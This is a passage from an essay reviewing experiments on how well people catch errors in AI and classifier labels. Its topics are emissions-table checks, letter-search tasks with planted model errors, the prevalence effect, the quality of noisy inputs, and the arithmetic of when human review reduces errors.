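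Participants could tell right labels from wrong ones about as well as the crowd workers' answers would predict (in signal detection terms, d′ was about 1.31, against a predicted 1.35 or so). However, the criterion moved from 0 to about 0.65, which means they leaned markedly towards accepting labels. A belief that AI is superior is unlikely to explain this, because participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had assigned the labels. On easy sentences, where they had no doubts to resolve, they caught nearly all the wrong labels.

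Participants did not always believe the labels they accepted. Those shown errors on undecidable sentences agreed with 86% of all the labels but guessed that only 78% were right. Papenmeier and colleagues found a similar gap among people who saw no errors, and suggest that participants accepted doubtful labels but remembered being unsure. A log of accepted labels would not record these doubts, though they may affect how willing someone is to use the system later.

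### Errors in tables of figures

The experiment by Beck and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026, is closer to office work. Its labels are figures, so a reviewer can see that a label is wrong without knowing the correct figure. The 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions.

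Beck and colleagues planted errors like those that language models had made on similar tables. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the digits were wrong and about 77% of those in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

Participants had read those rules in a tutorial, and a summary appeared at the bottom of every screen. For instance, a figure had to cover the whole company and could not be a percentage. Most participants still failed to apply the rules where they mattered, so showing the necessary information on the screen was not enough to make the error easy to notice.

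Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct label. In a table from BlackBerry's report, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions. 79% of participants flagged the figure as wrong.

Participants do not seem to have made these mistakes because they rushed. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and about as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

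Catch rates differed widely between kinds of error, and thousands of people took part, but there were very few tables. Each participant saw ten, and the results count only the last seven, four of which had wrong figures. Since there were four kinds of planted error, each catch rate may come from a single table. The 31% for rule-based errors could therefore partly reflect an unusually confusing table, and different rule-based errors might give quite a different number.

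### Typing a correction, attitudes and pay

Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged a figure. They flagged less often, which meant more missed errors but also fewer right figures rejected, and their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong and three were right, so the change in accuracy was

change in accuracy = (3/7 × fall in wrongful flag rate) − (4/7 × fall in catch rate).

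Accuracy stays the same if the wrongful flag rate falls by a third more than the catch rate, and rises if the wrongful flag rate falls further. In a hypothetical example, a 3-point fall in the catch rate and a 9-point fall in the wrongful flag rate would raise accuracy by about 2 points. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics, the difference in accuracy was no longer significant, so the safest conclusion is that typing a correction left accuracy about the same.

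Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in flags to the extra effort. Effort explains why people flagged less, but not why they became more selective. Looking for a replacement may have made them check the table again. Someone who doubted a correct figure would often find no better one, while someone who doubted a wrong figure might find the correct one nearby. The experiment does not test this. Even if it is true, a company that employs reviewers to find rare, costly errors may not want to miss more of them in exchange for fewer wrongful flags.

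Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A subset of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. Those who were more sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate than those who favoured it. They also rejected more correct figures, so at least part of their advantage came from flagging more readily.

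The mix of figures favoured people who were readier to flag errors. Someone who flagged 10 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong figures, without being better at telling them apart, would gain about 1.4 points of accuracy when four figures in seven are wrong. If only a tenth of the labels were wrong, as in the insurance company's letters, the same person would lose 8 points. The result is therefore weak grounds for recruiting sceptics as reviewers. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

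Two other changes had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth. They also made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions would change how people judged the remaining seven. They suggest that the bonus may have had no effect because participants were already trying their best, or because it was too small or seemed out of reach. Money is also unlikely to help people see an error they miss because they do not understand the rules. The task was short and gave no feedback, so participants who could not recognise the early errors had no reason to change their view of the AI.

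### Comparison and knowledge

People most often caught the emissions errors they could find by comparing the figure with the table. A figure with wrong digits may not be in the table at all. To catch a figure from the wrong year, the reviewer has to check the row and column labels but needs no other knowledge. But when an error breaks a rule, the reviewer may find the figure exactly where the AI says it is and take the match as confirmation.

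The sentences about jackets and laptops fit this pattern. The word "hood" contradicts the label "laptop" because everyone knows that laptops do not have hoods, but "a new cheap one" could describe either a jacket or a laptop. Spotting an error can also depend on specialist knowledge, as with the mistake about DNA copying that all 12 of Dong and colleagues' experts missed.

Reviewers therefore tend to catch a wrong label when they can see something that contradicts it and know enough to recognise the contradiction. The size of the error is a poorer guide to whether they will catch it. The same experts missed almost half of the largest planted errors in the scores, although a viewer could verify every one from the video. There is nothing printed to check a pacing score against, so the expert has to watch the video and judge the pacing. Blur or noise can also hide a contradiction, and when a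 classifier misses a tumour, there is no mark for the radiologist to question.

Sometimes nothing on the screen contradicts the label. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes a search for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. Google's AI-generated answer gave rates of between 5% and 7% for women over 35, and a second automatic answer on the same page repeated them. The answers appeared to confirm each other because both came from the same web page, whose figures covered only women who had used assisted reproduction. Both also left out the even higher rate for younger women in that group. The figures were copied accurately but did not answer the question, and the searcher could discover this only by opening the source.

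In another search, for the recommended amount of folate in pregnancy, two extracted answers differed by a factor of ten. The searcher opened both sources and found that the larger dose was for pregnancies at higher risk of a particular birth defect. These are only two anecdotes from one person's searches. In both, the answers had lost important context, but the searcher noticed this from the results alone only in the folate search, where two answers disagreed.

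### Whether current models still make easily seen errors

The best current models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, more than half of them about images. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

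*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, found consistent weaknesses in current models. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a stricter score counts a group only if the model answers all four correctly on four tries each. On that score, the five best of the 18 models averaged 86%, and the weakest scored 19%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrongly, so their results do not show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary work. They also required that a wrong answer be shocking from a model with otherwise impressive abilities, so the questions were easy for people. Nobody in the study had to check the models' answers, so it does not measure how often people catch these errors.

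Many of these errors would probably be easy to miss. If the right number of mugs is four and the model answers forty, a reviewer can reject the answer immediately. If it answers five, the reviewer has to count. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. About one case in six involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapping, such as keys bunched on a ring. The wording seldom gave the error away either, as the models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only about a fifth of the failed cases. (An AI judge sorted the failures, and a second one gave somewhat lower figures for near misses and expressions of doubt.)

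A smaller group of errors would be easy to see if reviewers could compare the model's working with its final label. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, 111 of them involving the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Most of the models' errors were of kinds that people are well placed to check. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. People were most accurate on image questions and less accurate on logic and arithmetic, where the models were strongest. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (rank correlation of −0.64).

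People working alone answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, which is below the best models' scores on the full set. Suppose a person who is right 91% of the time reviews 1,000 answers from a model that is right 97% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On about 27 questions, the person would be right and the model wrong, and on about 87, the model would be right and the person wrong. A reviewer who always preferred their own first answer would therefore replace about three correct answers with wrong ones for every wrong answer they fixed. Counting the mugs again would settle many of these disagreements because the evidence is in the picture, but rereading an emissions table helps much less if the reviewer doesn't understand the rules.

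## Missed cases and rare errors

Reviewers can miss an error even when the item is easy to judge. Suppose software marks possible tumours on chest scans. If it marks a harmless shadow, the radiologist can look at the spot and reject the false detection. A missed case is harder to catch because nothing on the screen shows the radiologist where to look, so finding the tumour takes as thorough a search of the whole scan as if there were no software. Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. A radiologist who has found nothing wrong with the last 200 scans has less reason to search the next one closely.

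In some workplaces, reviewers may never see the cases a classifier misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that flags likely mistakes in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, for staff to correct. Even when the simulated AI flagged every error it was able to detect, only 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target if staff reviewed flagged cases alone. The number rose to 27 when staff also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. These numbers depend on assumptions about staff and software, but any office that opens only the flagged files will miss the errors in the rest.

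### Searching for a T with a model's help

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) studied both problems in five experiments at Sandia National Laboratories. Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. The target was a T with an exactly centred crossbar, and the other letters looked like Ls because their crossbars were off-centre. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a T was present in each of 120 images, 72 of which contained one. In the first experiment, 37 people did this without help. They found about 74% of the Ts and were right on 80% of the images.

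In the second experiment, 208 other people saw the images with blue boxes around some letters. The instructions said that a machine learning algorithm had drawn the boxes and that it could be wrong. In fact, the researchers had placed them, and made them right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images, depending on the group. A third of the errors were false detections, with a box around an L and no T in the image. Another third were missed cases, with a T but no box. In the rest, the box surrounded an L while a T was elsewhere in the image, so a participant could correctly answer "present" without noticing that the box was wrong.

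| Model accuracy | False detections rejected | Missed Ts found |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

Participants could reject a false detection by glancing at one letter, and nearly all of them did so when the model made many mistakes. Those using the 95% accurate model rejected significantly fewer false detections than those using the 50% accurate one. Matzen and colleagues attribute this to complacency, though each participant in the 95% group saw only two false detections.

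When the model missed a T, participants found it less than 70% of the time at every level of accuracy. People without boxes in the first experiment had found 74%, so the model's help apparently made people worse at finding the Ts it had missed. The harm was probably larger than this comparison suggests, because the second experiment, unlike the first, admitted only workers with Amazon's "master" qualification, which rewards consistently good work. Those workers would presumably have found more than 74% unaided.

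The boxes still helped overall. Even the group with the 50% accurate model was right on 87% of images. Some of that gain may be due to the better workers, but participants without the qualification also scored above 80% in nearly all conditions of the later experiments.

Some participants with the 50% accurate model overestimated its accuracy. They were right on 67% of the images where it had made an error, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Overestimating the model may have made them search less, or they may have overestimated it because they had missed its errors.

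### The mix of errors

The third experiment had 587 participants, without the master qualification, and varied the type of error the model made. When all its errors were false detections, participants rejected 78% of them when the model was 70% accurate, 74% when it was 80% accurate and 64% when it was 90% accurate. When all its errors were missed Ts, participants found 48%, 43% and 37% of them at the same three accuracy levels. The difference between the two types of error was statistically significant, but the decline with rising accuracy was not.

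The averages for false detections don't show how much participants differed. Most rejected all or most of the false detections, but some accepted nearly every one. Five people did so with the 70% accurate model, and 11, about a third of the group, did so with the 90% accurate model.

Response times suggest that people failed in different ways on the two kinds of error. Participants who accepted a false detection answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably had not looked inside the box. On images with a missed T, participants took about as long whether or not they found it. Many had evidently searched without success, so telling them to pay attention would not help much.

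When the model made both kinds of error, false detections seemed to keep people alert. At 90% accuracy, participants rejected 89% of false detections when these made up two thirds of the errors, but only 50% when they made up one third. They found 44% and 26% of missed Ts, respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Matzen and colleagues suggest that designers could have a model mark doubtful targets too, since people are better at rejecting a false mark than at finding an unmarked target. An earlier experiment gives reason for caution. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people from a university look for mines in sonar images with an aid that was right 83% of the time. On one setting, the aid missed 22% of the mines and marked 12% of the images that had none. On the other, it missed 10% of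 the mines and marked 24% of the empty images. Participants were right on 81% of images with the first setting and 82% with the second, so reducing missed mines at the expense of more false detections barely improved their accuracy. After some practice, they were right on 84% in a block without the aid.

The difference may come from how easily reviewers can reject a false mark. Anyone who looks closely can see that a boxed letter is an L, but a mine on sonar looks much like other objects of its size. Marking more of the doubtful targets should help most when a reviewer can tell whether each one is real by looking at it.

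### What people are told to look for

In the last two experiments, Matzen and colleagues changed only the final screen of instructions. They told the 303 participants in the fourth experiment which images mattered most, and the 300 in the fifth which model errors to look out for. The figures below are simple averages over models that were 70%, 80% and 90% accurate.

| Final instruction | False detections rejected | Missed Ts found |
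|---|---|---|
| Categorise all images correctly | 43% | 26% |
| Images with a T matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Images without a T matter most | 57% | 42% |
| Look out for any model error | 59% | 37% |
| Look out for false detections | 47% | 29% |
| Look out for missed Ts | 43% | 31% |

Warning people about missed Ts did little to help them find any. Telling them that images without a T mattered most helped more than any other instruction. An image with a missed T has no box, so at first it looks like an image without a T, and people who wanted to get those images right searched them more carefully. A general warning about model errors also worked better than a plain request to categorise everything correctly. But even with the best instruction, participants overlooked more than half of the missed Ts.

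These percentages are a poor guide to what a professional would do. The workers received a flat two dollars and no feedback, and they faced no consequences for overlooking a T. Each participant with a 90% accurate model saw only four Ts that the model had missed. The researchers excluded anyone who was right on fewer than 60% of the images, but this did not remove people who copied the model. With the 70% accurate model, someone who answered "present" whenever there was a box would have been right on 80%. Such people may explain why participants in these two experiments rejected so few false detections, whereas the master workers had rejected about nine in ten.

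The simulated model also differs from a real one. Matzen and colleagues matched the images so that the Ts the model missed were no harder to see than the ones it found, which isolates the effect of the missing box. Real software probably misses faint or unusual targets more often, and people may find those difficult too.

### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger proportion of targets when fewer items contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In label review, the target is a wrong label, so someone checking a 99% accurate classifier is in a similar position to a baggage screener when one bag in a hundred contains a weapon.

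In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used a task resembling baggage screening to show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after each correct "absent" answer, people end the next search a little sooner, until they stop before they would normally have found the target.

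Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often see the target but have already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to find a tool among other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. Participants without that key missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, and the effect of prevalence was no longer significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might matter little to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and are unlikely to answer by reflex.

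A hospital experiment suggested that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, and all six found seven of them.

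The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so it probably does not explain the extra misses there. The radiologists also wrongly recalled fewer healthy women in the clinic (20% against 27%). This difference was not statistically significant, but one would expect it if rarity makes people less willing to report a cancer.

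When targets are rare, people seem to become less willing to report one (a change in criterion, in signal detection theory) but no worse at telling targets from other items (sensitivity). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that rarity shifted people's criterion towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

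The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "absent" was correct, so people can easily see that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for reviewers at work, many of whom never learn which of their answers were right. Fleck and Mitroff still found the effect without giving feedback.

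A change in criterion describes the answers people give but doesn't explain the mental processes behind them. Inattention may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

Some kinds of error can also be much rarer than errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A classifier that mislabels 5% of letters might confuse two particular categories only once in a thousand letters, and a reviewer who is alert to its usual mistakes could still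 miss that confusion.

### Changing how rare the targets seem

If people judge rarity from what they see, an organisation can influence their judgement without changing the real work. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, which here meant cancerous cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on these. The other two thirds were the real work, without feedback, and 20% of them were blasts for every participant. Only the share of blasts among the feedback images varied, at 20% for some participants and 50% for others.

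When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, the average participant missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and wrongly reported a blast for 10–15% of the other cells. Participants missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms when half the feedback images showed blasts. The mix of feedback images therefore changed how people judged the images in the real work, where the proportion of blasts stayed the same.

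This may have been a sensible response to the prizes, because participants were ranked only on the feedback images. When few of those were blasts, leaning towards "not a blast" improved their score. More balanced feedback does not necessarily reduce total errors. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, cutting the miss rate by one percentage point prevents two errors, while raising the false alarm rate by one point adds eight. Balancing the feedback is therefore worthwhile mainly when missing a blast is much worse than raising a false alarm.

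Pooling several people's answers does not remove a lean that they share. If each person catches a share q of the targets and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three catches

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

A majority vote catches fewer cases than its individual voters do when each voter catches less than half. For example, if three people each independently catch 40%, their majority catches about 35%. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in older data from students. When 10% of images were blasts, the average student missed 51% of them, and majority votes missed even more. On DiagnosUs, pooling nine yes-or-no answers still missed 28% of blasts when 20% of the feedback images were blasts.

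Half the participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, which allowed the researchers to correct the lean afterwards. They adjusted each person's probabilities, averaged nine of them, and then adjusted the average:

corrected log-odds = α × pooled log-odds + β.

They estimated α and β from the images with known answers. With feedback images that were 20% blasts, the corrected labels missed about 9% of blasts and gave false alarms on about 3% of other cells. Without the final adjustment, the pooled labels missed about 55% of blasts. Image classifiers trained on the various sets of labels showed much the same pattern of misses and false alarms as the labels.

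The participants labelled the cells themselves instead of reviewing a model's labels, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reviewers. The equivalent for label review would be to plant extra wrong labels whose correct values are known.

### When review reduces errors

With only two categories, a reviewer who rejects a label has automatically chosen the other one. Call the classifier's accuracy p, the catch rate h and the wrongful flag rate f. If the organisation overturns every flagged label, review corrects a share h(1 − p) of all labels and spoils a share fp. The number of errors falls only if

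h(1 − p) > fp.

Dong and colleagues' experts on EduPanel had a catch rate of 44% and a wrongful flag rate of 10%. If a reviewer with those rates checked 1,000 labels from a classifier that is right 95% of the time, they would correct 22 of the 50 wrong labels, leaving 28, and make 95 of the 950 right labels wrong. The total number of errors would rise from 50 to 123. This example borrows only the rates, since the experts' task used a five-point scale.

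Solving the condition for p gives the accuracy above which this kind of review does more harm than good:

p = h / (h + f) = 0.44 / 0.54, or about 81%.

| Classifier accuracy | Errors before review (per 1,000) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 238 |
| 80% | 200 | 192 |
| 90% | 100 | 146 |
| 95% | 50 | 123 |
| 99% | 10 | 105 |

The table treats all errors as equally harmful. At 95% accuracy, review still reduces total harm if each error it removes would have done more than about 4.3 times as much harm as each error it introduces. This might be true if the reviewer catches cancers the classifier missed but also causes unnecessary follow-up scans.

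It also assumes that the reviewer flags labels at the same rates regardless of the classifier's accuracy. The prevalence effect suggests that people flag less as errors become rarer, which would limit the damage. But the review still wouldn't be useful. In the standard signal detection model, a reviewer with the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.13) and the best possible criterion for a 95% accurate classifier would catch only about one of the 50 wrong labels, and would wrongly change a correct label nearly as often.

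The letter-search experiment shows how the benefit of review shrinks in practice. Someone who copied the model, answering "present" whenever there was a box, would have been right more often than the model's stated accuracy, because a box on the wrong letter still gives the right answer if there is a T elsewhere. Setting that copier beside the master workers gives this comparison:

| Model accuracy | Copying the model | Master workers |
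|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

The workers' own checking raised accuracy by 20 percentage points with the worst model but produced no measurable gain with the best. Workers without the qualification, when told only to categorise all the images correctly, were right on 83% of images with the 70% accurate model, 87% with the 80% accurate model and 92% with the 90% accurate model. Copying the models' labels would have made them right on 80%, 87% and 93%.

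An organisation can avoid much of the harm by having flagged labels checked again before changing them. In the example with 50 errors, the first reviewer flags 117 labels, of which 22 are wrong and 95 are right. Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates checks these independently, and the organisation changes a label only if both reject it. This corrects about ten labels and spoils about ten, so the total stays at 50 errors and the break-even accuracy rises from 81% to 95%. A specialist who upheld 90% of the justified flags and only 5% of the unjustified ones would reduce the total to about 35.

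A second reviewer is unlikely to be fully independent of the first, since a correct label that looks wrong to one person may well look wrong to another. Even a perfect second reviewer who sees only the flagged labels would miss the 28 errors that the first reviewer accepted.

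## Visible input quality

A reviewer can sometimes see a reason to doubt a label before reading it. If a scanned letter is smudged or missing its second page, the classifier had less information and may have mislabeled it. But the reviewer has less information too, so a poor input should make them more willing to overrule the label only if it reduces the classifier's accuracy more than their own.

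### What input quality means

Input quality is how much usable evidence an input contains for a given decision. Blur, noise, missing pages and missing context all lower it. Quality depends on the decision because a photograph too blurred to show a number plate may still show clearly that the vehicle is a lorry.

Poor quality often makes an item hard to classify, but not always. A smudged letter is easy to file if the word "COMPLAINT" is legible at the top. Items can also be hard to classify for other reasons. If a letter could be either a claim or a complaint, a sharper scan would not help.

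Model confidence is the probability a classifier gives to its own label, and it need not match what a person finds hard. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of human labels with the output of 13 classifiers on 10,000 small photographs. As classifier confidence rose, the classifiers' accuracy increased about nine times as steeply as people's did (slopes of 1.00 and 0.11), so a classifier's low confidence is a poor guide to whether a person will struggle. People were less accurate overall, at about 82% against 84.5–90%, but they did better than the classifiers on photographs where the classifiers had low confidence. Both people and classifiers did worse on photographs that people took longer to label or disagreed about more, which makes human difficulty a fair warning that the classifier may be wrong.

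An input can be of good quality and still be unfamiliar, meaning that it differs from the data used to train the classifier. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. A sharp X-ray from a new scanner could cause such a model to err, even though a radiologist would see nothing wrong with the image.

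Retraining can help to tell the two problems apart. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, describe an experiment in which a model assessed the same 100 slides of thyroid cells from scanner images and from smartphone photographs. The measure was AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive slide above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.978 for the scanner and 0.895 for the smartphone. Training the model on images with varied colours raised the smartphone figure to 0.960. The photographs evidently still held most of the evidence, and the model had not learned to use it. (The confidence intervals are wide, at 0.823–0.966 before the change and 0.918–1.000 after it.)

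### A warning and a loss of evidence

When an input is visibly poor, its label is more likely to be wrong, so reviewers have reason to flag it more readily. But the poor input also gives them less of the evidence they need to tell a wrong label from a right one. In signal detection terms, the higher chance of error justifies a lower criterion for flagging, while the loss of evidence reduces sensitivity (d′).

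The loss can cancel the warning entirely. Suppose that 8% of a classifier's labels are wrong on sharp photographs and 20% on noisy ones, and that noise cuts the reviewer's d′ from 2.5 to 1. If both kinds of reviewing mistake are equally harmful, the best criterion is the logarithm of the ratio of right labels to wrong ones, divided by d′. A reviewer who used it would get these results:

| Per 1,000 photographs | Sharp | Noisy |
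|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 80 | 200 |
| Best criterion | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 49 | 38 |
| Right labels flagged | 12 | 24 |

The noisy photographs have two and a half times as many wrong labels as the clear ones, yet the reviewer should flag about 61 labels in either case and will catch fewer of the wrong ones when the photographs are noisy. A reviewer who heeded only the warning and dropped the criterion to zero on the noisy photographs would catch 138 wrong labels but also flag 247 right ones. An auditor therefore can't conclude that someone ignored the noise just because they flagged labels no more often on poor inputs than on good ones.

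### Whether to overrule on a noisy photograph

Suppose a reviewer can name the object in a sharp photograph 95% of the time without help, and a model can do so 92% of the time. On noisy photographs the reviewer is right only 60% of the time. One model falls to 80% on these and another, less robust, falls to 45%. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, 1,000 photographs of each kind divide up as follows:

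| Photographs | Both right | Only reviewer right | Only model right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, model 92% right | 874 | 76 | 46 | 4 |
| Noisy, model 80% right | 480 | 120 | 320 | 80 |
| Noisy, model 45% right | 270 | 330 | 180 | 220 |

On the sharp photographs, a reviewer who always keeps their own answer gets 30 more right than one who always accepts the model's. On the noisy photographs, the reviewer who keeps their own answer gets 200 fewer right with the sturdier model, but 150 more with the weaker one. Noise makes the sturdier model wrong two and a half times as often, but it makes the reviewer wrong eight times as often, so a rise in the model's error rate does not by itself justify overruling it.

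The photographs in the last two rows could be identical. Someone looking at a noisy picture can judge how badly the noise affects their own sight, but not how badly it affects the model. To know that, they need the model's record on similar pictures with known correct labels.

Averages for all noisy photographs also hide differences between them. Suppose the reviewer feels sure of a third of the photographs and is right on 90% of those and 45% of the rest, so their average is still 60%. If the sturdier model is right on 80% of both groups, the reviewer should keep their own answer when sure and accept the model's otherwise. They would then be right on about 83% of the photographs, more than either would get alone.

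Reviewers can also refuse to judge a poor input and ask for a better one. If a fresh, sharp photograph restores reviewers to 95% accuracy, replacing 1,000 noisy photographs prevents 150 errors compared with always accepting the sturdier model's answer. A new photograph is therefore worth taking if the burden of getting it is less than 15% of the harm of an error. With the weaker model, the best simple policy is for reviewers to keep their own answers, and the threshold for taking a new photograph rises to 35%.

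An organisation could avoid about half of these requests by making them only when the reviewer and the more robust model disagree. If their mistakes were unrelated and there were many categories, they would seldom agree on the same wrong label. But noise that makes a cat look like a dog may mislead both, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the label is correct.

Some inputs cannot be replaced, such as a letter from someone who has died, and a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. Even then, the reviewer needs a way to record that the input is too poor to judge. Without one, many will accept the label, as Papenmeier and colleagues' participants did when in doubt, and those labels will look the same in the record as ones they had confirmed. Li and Wang recommend checks on image quality, a model that abstains on inputs it cannot support, and a route to expert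 review, but their review does not test these proposals.

### Different mistakes on the same noisy photographs

The example assumed that the reviewer's mistakes and the model's were unrelated. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how closely they are related. They distorted 1,200 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, at four levels each to make 4,800 images. The distortion, called phase noise, moves the patterns of light and dark that make up a picture out of line, so shapes are harder to recognize. The study's 145 participants made nearly 29,000 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, each in four versions with different amounts of retraining on noisy images, labelled the same pictures.

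People and classifiers often failed on different pictures. All six people who saw certain distorted pictures of cars, cats and bears named them correctly and confidently, while at most one of the five classifiers did. On other pictures, at least four classifiers were right and at most one person was. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that, at the lowest noise level, the scores implicitly given to each category had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers.

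A lower correlation makes a second opinion more useful. In the paper's statistical model, each judge's evidence for the right category has a strength, measured in standard deviations as d′ is. When two judges are equally good, combining them gives

combined strength = single strength × √(2 / (1 + correlation)).

A correlation of 0.7 raises the strength by about 8%, and one of 0.4 raises it by about 20%. A person would therefore gain more from an equally good classifier than from an equally good colleague. The advantage disappears if the classifier is much worse than the colleague. Combining a person with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always beat combining two people.

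Confidence ratings became more useful as the pictures got noisier. Steyvers and colleagues combined one person's answer with one classifier's in several ways and averaged the results over five classifiers. The best method used both confidence ratings and corrected for the mistakes that the person and the classifier each tended to make in each category. It was right on 93.3% of pictures at the lowest noise level and 74.8% at the highest. A method that used only the two labels was right on 89.5% and 63.6%, so the extra information added about 4 percentage points at the lowest level and 11 at the highest. A noisy picture still contains some evidence, and confidence helps show whether the person or the classifier has detected it.

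However, the computer combined the answers, and no participant saw a classifier's answer. These results show how much a person and a classifier could gain from each other on noisy pictures, but not whether a reviewer would achieve that gain.

Retraining also changed whether people or classifiers coped better with noise. Some versions trained on distorted pictures were more accurate than people at high noise levels. A reviewer cannot judge from how bad a picture looks whether to trust a retrained version or one without that training, because both can receive the same picture.

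### Reviewing noisy photographs with an AI's help

The same group then let people see the AI's answers in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people sort 256 photographs into the 16 categories. The photographs had eight levels of noise, from none to enough to make them nearly unrecognisable. Each person worked with one of three versions of a classifier: one less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Participants had its help on 192 photographs and worked alone on 64. The screen showed the 16 categories in green, with darker shades for those the AI rated more probable. After every answer, participants learned the right category.

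Participants classified photographs more accurately with help from any of the three versions of the AI, including the one that was less accurate than they were. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues report that participants came close to a theoretical maximum, which counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI could classify it. The researchers conclude that participants showed no automation bias.

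The test for automation bias was lenient. It compared participants' accuracy with the score they would have got by always copying the AI. With the two better versions of the AI, their accuracy was close to the AI's. The comparison rules out constant copying, but participants could still have deferred too often on some photographs and too seldom on others and reached a similar average. A breakdown by confidence is more persuasive, because participants who were unsure did better than they would have by copying the AI.

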